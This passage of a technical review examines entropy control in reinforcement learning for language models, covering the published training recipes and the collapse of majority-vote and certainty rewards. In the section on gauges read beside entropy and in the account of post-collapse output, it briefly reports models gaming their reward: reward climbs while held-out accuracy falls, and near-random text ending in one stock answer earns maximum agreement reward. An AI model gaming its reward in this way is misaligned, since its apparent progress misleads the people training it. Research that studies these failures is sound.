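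The OPEFO paper chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. For a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, it prints averages of 48.9% for Clip-Cov and 49.2% for KL-Cov, but the individual scores average 50.3% for both, almost the same as the average for GRPO with one update per batch.

### Entropy or smaller updates?

Every method above also changes the size or placement of the updates, so a gain in accuracy does not show that entropy caused it. Jin and colleagues' runs come closest to separating the effect of entropy from that of the updates, because several methods ended at nearly the same entropy. Each run made four updates per batch unless marked otherwise.

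| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Maths, single try | Maths, pass@64 | Coding, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger advantages at high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Random removal of positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
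| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |

The last four methods ended with entropies within 0.03 nats of each other, but their single-try accuracy in maths differed by 2.6 points, as large as the range across the whole table. The run with the lowest entropy was the second most accurate. How a method changes the updates seems to matter more for single-try accuracy than the entropy it ends with.

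By contrast, every run that kept more entropy than GRPO solved more problems in 64 tries (pass@64), as one would expect if entropy preserves alternative solutions. The gains are between 1 and 5 points, and some may be noise. GRPO with one update per batch and no entropy control also did as well as KL-Cov.

Random removal is a useful control for Clip-Cov because it also deletes the gradient of a few tokens but ignores their covariance. The two methods had the same single-try accuracy, but Clip-Cov scored 2.7 points higher at pass@64. Choosing tokens by covariance may therefore help diversity, though one pair of runs is not enough to be sure.

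Higher entropy hurt first-try accuracy in coding, which the models had not trained on. Models trained with GRPO solved 12.4% of coding problems on the first try, while those trained with the methods that held entropy near 0.2 nats solved 7% to 8%. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and first-try accuracy was −0.89. One possible reason is that a single unlikely token can break a program. The share of coding problems solved in 64 tries hardly changed.

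Other studies also suggest that the updates matter. In the OPEFO paper, GRPO with one update per batch lost nearly all its entropy but scored within a point of Clip-Cov. That run used a learning rate 2.8 times as high, whereas Jin and colleagues kept theirs fixed and saw no such benefit from single updates. Both results could therefore reflect how far the model moved on each batch. STEER improved GRPO by 4.4 points, but RLOO and OPO, which are both built around single updates, by only about 1 point each. In Petrenko and colleagues' runs with the larger model, RLOO without any entropy control scored highest on the harder AppWorld test and tied with ADAPO on the standard test.

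The evidence mainly supports using entropy control to keep alternative solutions available and to prevent collapse in runs where it would otherwise occur. The large gains in single-try accuracy are more likely to come from smaller or better-targeted updates than from higher entropy itself. A direct test would compare an entropy method with plain GRPO at the same total update size, over several random seeds.

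## How published open training recipes monitor entropy

A team in the middle of a long training run has to decide from its logs alone whether falling entropy calls for action. Several teams that published recipes for reasoning models described how they made that decision. They agree that an early collapse in entropy is a bad sign, but they differ on how much entropy is enough and on what to do when it runs low.

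### Skywork-OR1 and its minimum level

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters at Skywork AI. They started from models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating a stronger model. At each step, the team estimated entropy from the latest rollouts. When the estimate fell below a target of 0.2 nats, the adaptive entropy bonus described in the previous section switched on.

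The weight of this bonus starts at zero and grows by 0.005 at every step that entropy stays below the target. That increment is ten times the fixed weight of 0.0005 that made entropy rise until the model broke down when the team tested fixed weights on a partly trained 7B model. At a fixed weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. The controller can use larger weights because it switches the bonus off once entropy is back above 0.2.

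As printed, the rule also subtracts 0.005 from the weight at every step where entropy is above the target, with no lower limit. After 100 such steps the weight would be −0.5, and the next time entropy fell below 0.2, the rule would penalize entropy instead of rewarding it. He and colleagues define the weight as non-negative, so their software presumably stops it at zero.

They built the controller because no fixed weight worked across their runs. In an early experiment, a weight of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse and improved test accuracy, but it made entropy explode in the partly trained model. With a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another, with all other settings the same.

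He and colleagues also investigated the cause of the collapse. Their baseline made one update per batch of 64 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no entropy control, and its entropy declined gradually. With two or four updates per batch, entropy dropped to very small values within a few steps and test accuracy stalled. Splitting a batch also makes each update noisier, so the team tested the effect of noise by running single updates on batches of 32 and 16 prompts. These runs did not collapse early, and they eventually overtook the multi-update runs that used the same number of prompts per update. The likely cause is therefore training on rollouts from an older version of the model. Enlarging the batch to 256 prompts while keeping four updates did not help, and entropy may even have fallen faster.

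The controller kept entropy from collapsing in the four-update run, which also scored higher. But the run's entropy remained unstable, perhaps because the bonus also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. The team recommends using the controller only with one or two updates per batch.

A team that can use single updates may hardly need the controller. The baseline without it reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on a coding benchmark. The released 7B model, trained with the controller, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6% on the same benchmarks. The two runs also differed in batch size, context length and number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect.

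### NVIDIA's resets of the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA ran prolonged training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series. The training used about 136,000 problems in five fields and took some 16,000 GPU hours. The team tracked entropy, KL divergence from the reference model, response length, and scores on a validation set drawn from five benchmarks.

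The team used entropy mainly to choose training settings. Under plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A small KL penalty, a wider upper clip and a Skywork-style adaptive bonus each reduced the collapse. The team chose the first two because the bonus needs a carefully calibrated target. It also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which raised entropy at the start and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

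Tightening the lower clip from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy, as expected from the theory of clipping, but the model learned less well, so the team kept 0.2.

Most interventions during training were responses to the other three curves. *Scaling Up RL* divides training into eight consecutive runs. When validation scores worsened at the end of the first, the team performed what it calls a hard reset, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and clearing the optimizer's state (its running averages of past gradients). In the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the team penalised responses that did not end properly. When progress slowed again, the team doubled the number of rollouts per prompt to 32 and made two more resets.

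The reset addresses a side effect of the KL penalty. As the model improves, it moves away from the reference model, and the penalty grows until it cancels much of the reward's effect. Replacing the reference with the current model returns the divergence to zero, so the model can move again, while the penalty still discourages abrupt changes.

The second run is the best evidence that resets work, because it kept the first run's setup and its validation scores kept improving. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Later resets coincided with new data, rewards or rollout counts, so the effect of the resets alone is unclear. The comparison between the first two runs also doesn't separate the effect of the new reference model from that of clearing the optimizer.

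Skywork dropped the KL penalty. In its test, a second stage of training still used the original model as the reference, and the penalty pulled the trained model back towards it. The divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. A likely reason for Skywork's disagreement with the NVIDIA team is that Skywork's penalty was ten times as strong (0.001 against 0.0001) and its reference stayed fixed. The NVIDIA team suggests that removing the penalty suits base models, while models that already reason well benefit from keeping it, but this cannot explain the disagreement because both teams started from DeepSeek's distilled models.

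### Adjusting the clip during a run

*Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained Magistral Medium and a smaller model, of which it released only the smaller model's weights. During training, the team manually adjusted the upper clipping limit between 0.26 and 0.28 to keep the entropy of its groups of rollouts stable. ADAPO automates this adjustment. Mistral also removed the KL penalty, reasoning that the model moves far from its reference anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference model in memory takes too many resources.

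Mistral's range is narrow, but other teams' results suggest that small differences in the limit can matter. Upper limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented early collapse in Skywork's four-update run and improved accuracy. At 0.28, the value *DAPO* recommends, the run's entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. NVIDIA got its best validation scores at 0.4, though its final recipe combined that limit with a KL penalty. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Qwen3-8B trained on Codeforces problems lost entropy steadily at 0.2 and did poorly on the test. A higher limit raised entropy and greatly improved accuracy.

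A limit copied from another recipe can therefore make entropy collapse or explode. The entropy curve shows which is happening while the run is still in progress.

### A run log from collapse to overshoot

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the fullest account of one practitioner's decisions. The book covers the search agent mentioned earlier, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

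In the first version, entropy collapsed from 0.188 to 0.070. The run did not crash, so it still appeared to be working on the dashboard after learning had stalled.

Verma then added an entropy bonus. A large bonus made entropy explode and the output incoherent. A smaller one, in the third version, did not stabilize it either. The fourth version widened the upper clip, which only delayed the collapse. Verma considers this the most misleading outcome, because a test of a few hundred steps would have looked successful.

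The fifth version used Clip-Cov with an upper clip of 0.28 and no bonus. Entropy overshot, dipped, then overshot again by a smaller amount. Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, but by step 750 entropy had drifted down to about 0.64. This is still more than three times the 0.188 at which the first version started, so Clip-Cov did not just keep entropy at its original level.

Verma reports that the slow decline after step 500 coincided with better answers, with gains of 8.4 percentage points on one set of simple factual questions and 5.6 on another. But the test used for the headline scores had only about 36 questions per set, so these gains amount to three questions on the first set and two on the second. The agent's best score on the second set was 66.7%, but it scored only 44.0% in one later test with 500 questions and 55.6% in another. The fifth version also had a new reward that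 credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. The log is good evidence that Clip-Cov can stop a collapse in a search agent, but not of how much the extra entropy improved the answers.

A second series of runs, on repairing software with Qwen3-14B, collapsed much faster. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and responses shrank to around four tokens. The reward was 1 if the repaired program passed its tests and 0 otherwise, and the model rarely earned a 1. Adding Clip-Cov and a KL penalty prevented a collapse in the next run. In the third, entropy was stable but reward declined, which Verma traced to how the loss averaged over long and short responses. The sixth run remained stable for 146 steps, but the model still did not learn, probably because the tasks were too hard for a model of that size.

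### The same entropy in stalled and improving runs

Verma also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. One run added a little random noise to the router and used GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), an algorithm that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The run's entropy was very low, and Verma gives a range of 0.05 to 0.08 for this group of runs. Verma at first described such low entropy as wasted. But validation accuracy was still climbing and rewards still varied between rollouts, so Verma withdrew that verdict and now calls this kind of narrowing productive.

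The search agent had stopped learning at an entropy of 0.070, in the middle of that range, while another run was still improving at the same level.

Elsewhere in the book, Verma suggests that other practitioners start with a rule of intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. This rule would have caught the search agent's collapse, but it would also have interrupted the maths run, which was improving. For this reason, Verma warns against stopping a run on entropy alone.

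In another chapter, Verma ranks the methods in the same family as those in the maths runs by the highest entropy each could sustain, with values from 2.68 to 3.84. These are at least 30 times the figures quoted for the low-entropy runs, so the two sets probably measure different things. The conclusion about productive narrowing rests on the rising validation accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the entropy log.

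### Why the numbers do not transfer

The table sets the recipes side by side. *DAPO* is included for comparison.

| Recipe | Starting model | Aim for entropy | Warning sign | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 32B | At least 0.2 nats | Entropy below target | Adaptive bonus, few updates per batch |
| *Scaling Up RL* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | No early collapse | Validation drop, plateau, KL spike, sudden growth in length | Reset of reference and optimizer |
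| *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3 | Stable level | Drift in group entropy | Upper clip moved between 0.26 and 0.28 |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | Slow rise | Rapid fall, near-identical rollouts | Upper clip of 0.28 |
| Verma, search agent | Qwen3-4B | Steady band | Fall from 0.188 to 0.070 | Clip-Cov |

Skywork's target would make no sense for Verma's search agent, whose entropy started below 0.2, because the agent would count as collapsed before its first update. Verma advises comparing entropy only between runs on the same task with similar models, because some tasks leave more room for choice than others.

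The teams also sampled at different temperatures, 1.0 at Skywork and 1.2 at NVIDIA, which by itself shifts measured entropy. Mistral found that telling its model to "be as casual and as long as you want" raised entropy, so two teams could log different values for the same weights just because their prompts differed.

The choice of training problems can change the measured entropy even within one run. Skywork, NVIDIA and Mistral all discard prompts on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. At the start of each stage, Skywork also removes the problems that its model fully solved in the previous one. Suppose that half the tokens come from solved problems, with an average entropy of 0.1 nats, and half from unsolved ones, with an average of 0.3. The overall average is 0.2 nats. Removing the solved problems raises it to 0.3, even though the model hasn't changed.

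The software also differs in which text it averages over. Park and colleagues average over responses from the version of the model that sampled the batch. After several updates on that batch, the average measures the new model's uncertainty on the old model's text. A search agent's text also contains documents that the model did not write. The short routine that Verma prints averages over every position it receives, so it includes those documents unless the user masks them.

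One way to avoid these differences is to compare each run's entropy with its own starting value. *PAEC* (2026) averages entropy over the first few updates, sets a minimum relative to that average, and applies a penalty only when entropy falls below the minimum. In Verma's first search run, a minimum of half the starting value would be 0.094, so the penalty would have applied well before entropy reached 0.070. The minimum still depends on how many updates are averaged, because entropy often falls fastest at the start. *PAEC* also averages over selected positions, so its values are not comparable with a log that covers all tokens. A relative minimum does not show whether the starting model was already too narrow.

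### Gauges that teams read beside entropy

Entropy, response length, KL divergence and the clip fraction can be computed without known answers. These recipes usually use reward and validation accuracy, which require known answers, to interpret changes in the other metrics.

The spread of rewards within a group shows whether the model can still learn from its rollouts. The spread often vanishes during an entropy collapse, but it also vanishes when a model writes eight very different responses that are all wrong. Entropy then looks normal even though the gradient is zero. Verma treats that case as a problem with the data and recommends choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty or giving partial credit.

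Response length can expose failures that average entropy hides, such as the endless repetition in NVIDIA's third run. But longer responses are not always a bad sign. The documentation of the training library verl (verl's *Recipe*, 2025) describes a KL-Cov run in which responses became steadily longer while test accuracy stayed above the baseline's. Verma's more specific warning sign is that typical length keeps rising while the share of right answers stays flat.

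Reward can rise because fewer responses are cut off at the length limit, even if the model's answers are not improving. At the start of training, about 40% of the responses from Skywork's maths model were cut off, and each of these earned zero. Training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because the model learned to finish within the limit. Accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply over the same period. He and colleagues call the share of cut-off responses the "clip ratio", which is easily confused with the clip fraction, the share of tokens or responses whose gradient is blocked by clipping.

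The clip fraction is mostly useful for finding faulty settings. GSPO needs clipping limits of a few ten-thousandths, because its ratio is an average over a whole response and stays very close to 1. With the usual limit of 0.2, the fraction is close to zero. A fraction near 100% means almost nothing in the batch contributes to learning. In mixture-of-experts models trained with ordinary GRPO, Verma interprets a rising fraction as a sign that the probability ratios have become unreliable, since about 10% of tokens go to different experts after an update.

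KL divergence from the reference can reveal changes that entropy does not, because a model can keep the same entropy while shifting its probability to different responses. If KL rises steeply along with reward, the model may be learning quickly or exploiting a flaw in the reward. Verma also checks accuracy on held-out problems and treats a fall as evidence of a flaw. In one of the search runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy declined.

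For agents, simple counts of behaviour can also help. In four failed runs of Verma's search agent, the reward fell about 15 training steps after the number of turns per question jumped. As a rule of thumb from those runs, Verma suggests saving a checkpoint when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level.

Each of these curves can have several causes. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large open reasoning model, reports that reward failed to grow because the training and sampling programs computed at different precision. A team that saw only the flat reward might have blamed poor exploration and raised entropy, which would not have fixed the problem. Comparing the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens is a more direct check for this mismatch, and it also needs no answer key.

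## Rewarding a model for agreement or certainty

The methods described so far all check the model's answers against a known solution or a set of tests. Methods that use an intrinsic reward omit that check and instead reward the model more as its answers agree more or its tokens become more predictable. This makes lower entropy close to the goal of training, whereas it is a side effect in ordinary reinforcement learning.

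### How the rewards work

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled test problems themselves. The model answers each problem several times. A rollout $y_i$ with final answer $a_i$ earns 1 if that answer is the most common one in the group, $\hat a$, and 0 otherwise:

$$r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues developed the same reward at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), and also applied it to large training sets. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced a softer version, EMPO, which rewards each rollout by the share of the group whose answers mean the same thing as its own. EMPO skips prompts on which the answers vary too much or too little.

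When rollouts are rewarded for matching the majority answer, GRPO computes their advantages as usual. If five of eight rollouts agree, each of the five gets +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. If seven agree, each gets +0.38 and the remaining one gets −2.65. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that these growing penalties drive entropy collapse. Once all eight agree, the prompt no longer contributes to the update.

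Certainty rewards need no vote. In RENT, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low next-token entropy, averaged over the response:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. One version of EM-RL uses the same reward, and another uses the average log-probability of the sampled tokens. A related method, EM-FT, lowers token entropy directly by gradient descent without computing a reward, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes in an updated version.

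Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr).$$

In the three-token example, moving the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 raises self-certainty from 0.32 to 1.98 and RENT's reward from −0.80 to −0.11.

### Why the majority answer takes over

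He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a different team from Skywork's, argue that all these rewards lead to sharpening: they move probability towards what the model already preferred, without adding information. Their main derivation covers majority voting. It starts from the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with the current model as the reference. At the optimum, every response that ends in the majority answer becomes $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely relative to every other response. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability is

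$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each ideal round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The increase does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer rises just as quickly.

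A real update covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the same answer stays in the majority throughout and every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal. As stated, the theorem requires only that the probability rise at each step, which would also let it level off at, say, 70%, but the proof uses the stronger minimum-fraction condition. In the ideal case, the probability left on other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, so it falls to about 37% of its previous value when $\beta = 1$.

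To check the assumptions, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four maths problems, one at a time, for 50 steps. The majority answer never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%. These runs used 1,024 rollouts per step, which makes the vote very stable, while the main experiments used eight.

The compounding also depends on the penalty's reference. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model, the optimum would be the same in every round, so the answer in the example would reach 64% and stop there. Even with a fixed reference, a weak penalty offers little protection. With $\beta = 0.005$, the value He and colleagues tested, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the majority answer, and in their run this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no KL penalty, so the theorem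 is an idealised model of them.

The theorem predicts that final-answer entropy falls to zero, but it allows many derivations of the same answer. Token entropy could therefore stay well above zero even when the model always gives the same answer to each question.

For the other rewards, the argument is only a sketch. It relies on more probable responses earning higher rewards, which is not always true of self-certainty.

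### When the runner-up wins

The first assumption can fail when groups of rollouts are small. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that answered ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. A question counted as locked in once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the question sets on which training continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in answers later lost its lead.

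Which letter wins depends on early sampling noise when two start close together. If each answer had its own separate logit, the runner-up's chance of winning would be approximately

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $z_1 - z_2$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\eta$ the effective step size, $\bar\sigma$ the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Larger steps give the runner-up a better chance because a few unlucky votes then move the model further. In one simulated question with eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

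This formula failed on real networks because updates to the trailing answers also change the gap between the leading answers. A simulation that included these effects predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. Training on many questions together added further interference. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. The experiments used no clipping or KL penalty, and the results may differ for long reasoning.

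### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 maths problems released with *DAPO*, basing rewards on majority votes in one run and on true answers in another. On three competition benchmarks, majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, and that reward agreed less and less often with the one based on true answers. Entropy also fell faster with majority voting.

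They then varied the temperature, the number of updates per batch, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Majority voting was most stable with a single update per batch, and 64 updates per batch led to collapse within 20 steps. More rollouts make each vote more reliable, but they also made the model collapse sooner. Runs with 32 rollouts per prompt collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

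The study concludes that intrinsic rewards always rise and then fall. Self-certainty is a partial exception. It stayed stable at every number of rollouts tested but brought little improvement.

Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a different algorithm, RLOO. On two easier or smaller training sets, training on majority-vote answers reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. On the *DAPO* problems, accuracy with majority-vote answers peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy collapsed.

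After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. This earned the maximum reward because all rollouts for a prompt agreed. Token entropy was very high, but final-answer entropy must have been close to zero. A developer checking only for a drop in token entropy would have missed this failure.

The form of the reward affects how training fails. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and saw three patterns:

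- Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers. If every token has probability 0.9, ten tokens earn 0.35 but 100 tokens earn only 0.00003.
- The two rewards that average over tokens, negative entropy and log-probability, led to repetition. Adding 200 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats to a 100-token response at 0.3 nats lowers its average entropy to 0.11 nats, without changing the answer.

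Early gains can also be misleading, because some come from formatting. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared RENT with a reward based only on whether the answer was in the correct format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reached 28.0% with the format reward and 64.5% with RENT. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the benchmark MATH500, the two rewards gave nearly identical scores, 55.8% and 55.9%. RENT's clearest gain beyond formatting was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 27.0%, compared with 13.9% for the format reward and 17.2% for TTRL. However, the model had trained on the same 30 problems it was tested on, without their answers.

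### What happens to a single problem

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects errors by training 25 copies of a model, each on a single problem, with log-probability as the reward. They compared each model's most likely response before and after training. In 22 runs, that response stayed right or wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The direction of change depended on whether the highest-reward rollout was usually correct.

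Training on one problem can still change the answer to another. When the same team trained a model on six problems whose highest-reward rollouts were mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved when the model was trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

The size of the training set also affects whether training collapses. With the batch size and number of steps held constant, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and accuracy on other benchmarks improved.

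He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems makes the model memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. Shafayat and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the rollouts soon agree on every problem in a small set, so the gradient disappears. A large set keeps supplying problems on which they disagree. Both explanations could be true, since the model would also move less if the gradient disappeared early. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) instead derives a size threshold from how updates on one problem affect others through shared parameters.

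A model can train stably on a small set and still lock in. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to the same 16.7%. After training, the model solved five of the problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25.

### Why wrong votes can still help

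Training can raise single-try accuracy above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which would be impossible if it only sharpened each problem's initial majority answer. On AIME 2024, the most common answer among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL, He and colleagues measured a single-try accuracy of 68.1%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the effect that prompts in a batch have on one another. In a batch of many prompts, over 99% of the change in the model's response to any one prompt comes from the gradients of the others. Errors that point in different directions largely cancel, while correct votes reinforce one another. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 prompts, yet the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

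They tested the explanation by corrupting true rewards in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting expected update and the original, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at 1 within error. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones lowered it to 0.29. Majority voting gave a cosine of 0.997. A self-certainty reward gave 0.90, probably because it favours the same kind of response on every prompt.

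Training also corrected some majority answers on problems outside the training set. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

True answers still improved the model more, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for TTRL's reward. The training comparison covered only 20 steps of one model, so it explains the early gains better than the later collapse. The gains probably give way to collapse when the model drifts towards one stock answer and makes the same error on many prompts, so that its errors point in the same direction and no longer cancel.

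### Why some models improve and others get worse

Suppose two models each give the right answer in 40% of samples on every problem. The most common wrong answer appears in 25% of the first model's samples and 50% of the second's. The right answer is therefore the most common one only for the first model, so complete sharpening takes that model to 100% accuracy and the second to zero. Real models have problems of both kinds, and updates shared across problems can move some from one kind to the other, but the mix at the start strongly affects the result.

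*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few rollouts from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More rollouts reduce the first kind, but detecting the second generally requires outside supervision.

A model's earlier training changes that mix. He et al. measured how often the majority-vote reward for individual rollouts matched the true reward. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, agreement stayed above 80%. It fell almost to zero by step 200 in the untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. They propose using the time to collapse to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning.

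The untuned models began with higher entropy but collapsed sooner, and Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In these runs, neither higher starting entropy nor larger size meant that a model would last longer before collapsing.

The order of training also matters. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), reinforcement learning kept improving a model that had first gone through entropy minimisation. When reinforcement learning came first, entropy minimisation steadily lowered accuracy on four maths benchmarks. This may be because reinforcement learning had already concentrated the model's probabilities, so sharpening them further was mostly harmful.

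### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues found that a labelled validation set of 1% of the *DAPO* problems was enough to identify the peak, though this requires a few known answers. They also tried two methods that use no labels during training. Using fixed majority votes from the starting model, instead of updating them, kept training stable at similar accuracy. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial agreement delayed collapse through three passes.

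Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but updates based on them moved the model much less in the direction that training on true answers would. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps fresh votes and blocks the gradient on the answer tokens, so that training cannot directly raise the probability of one stock answer.

Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, rewards novelty as well as agreement. It converts each rollout's reasoning into a vector and compares the vectors. If $\bar s_i$ is a rollout's average similarity to others on its side of the vote and $m_i$ its highest similarity to any rollout, its novelty is

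$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i + m_i).$$

EVOL-RL rescales novelty to between 0 and 1 separately within the majority and the minority. A rollout in the majority then earns a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one in the minority earns between −1 and −0.5. The method also uses a wider upper clip and an entropy bonus. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

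| Method | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@16 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 10.0% | 28.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| EMPO | 11.8% | 31.6% | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| EVOL-RL | 19.0% | 43.2% | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| EVOL-RL, no wider clip or bonus | 12.8% | 38.8% | 12.5% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL, no novelty reward | 12.1% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 34.8% |

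The novelty reward preserved alternative solutions even without the entropy bonus and the wider clip, but much of the gain in single-try accuracy (pass@1) depended on combining it with the wider clip. Removing only the entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.4 on AIME 2025. The novelty reward can keep a right answer available for longer, but it cannot overturn a wrong majority vote, because minority answers always receive less reward than majority answers.

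Other methods adjust how much weight the majority vote gets. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong and otherwise marks some answers as wrong. It also describes RESTRAIN, which penalises low-confidence responses, and SPINE, which updates only high-entropy tokens. None of these methods adds outside evidence about which answer is right.

Outside checks can keep a popular but false answer from being rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check responses before the vote determines the reward. In *JURY-RL*, the vote only proposes an answer, and a formal proof check decides whether it earns the reward. Such checks work only on problems that a tool or proof checker can handle.

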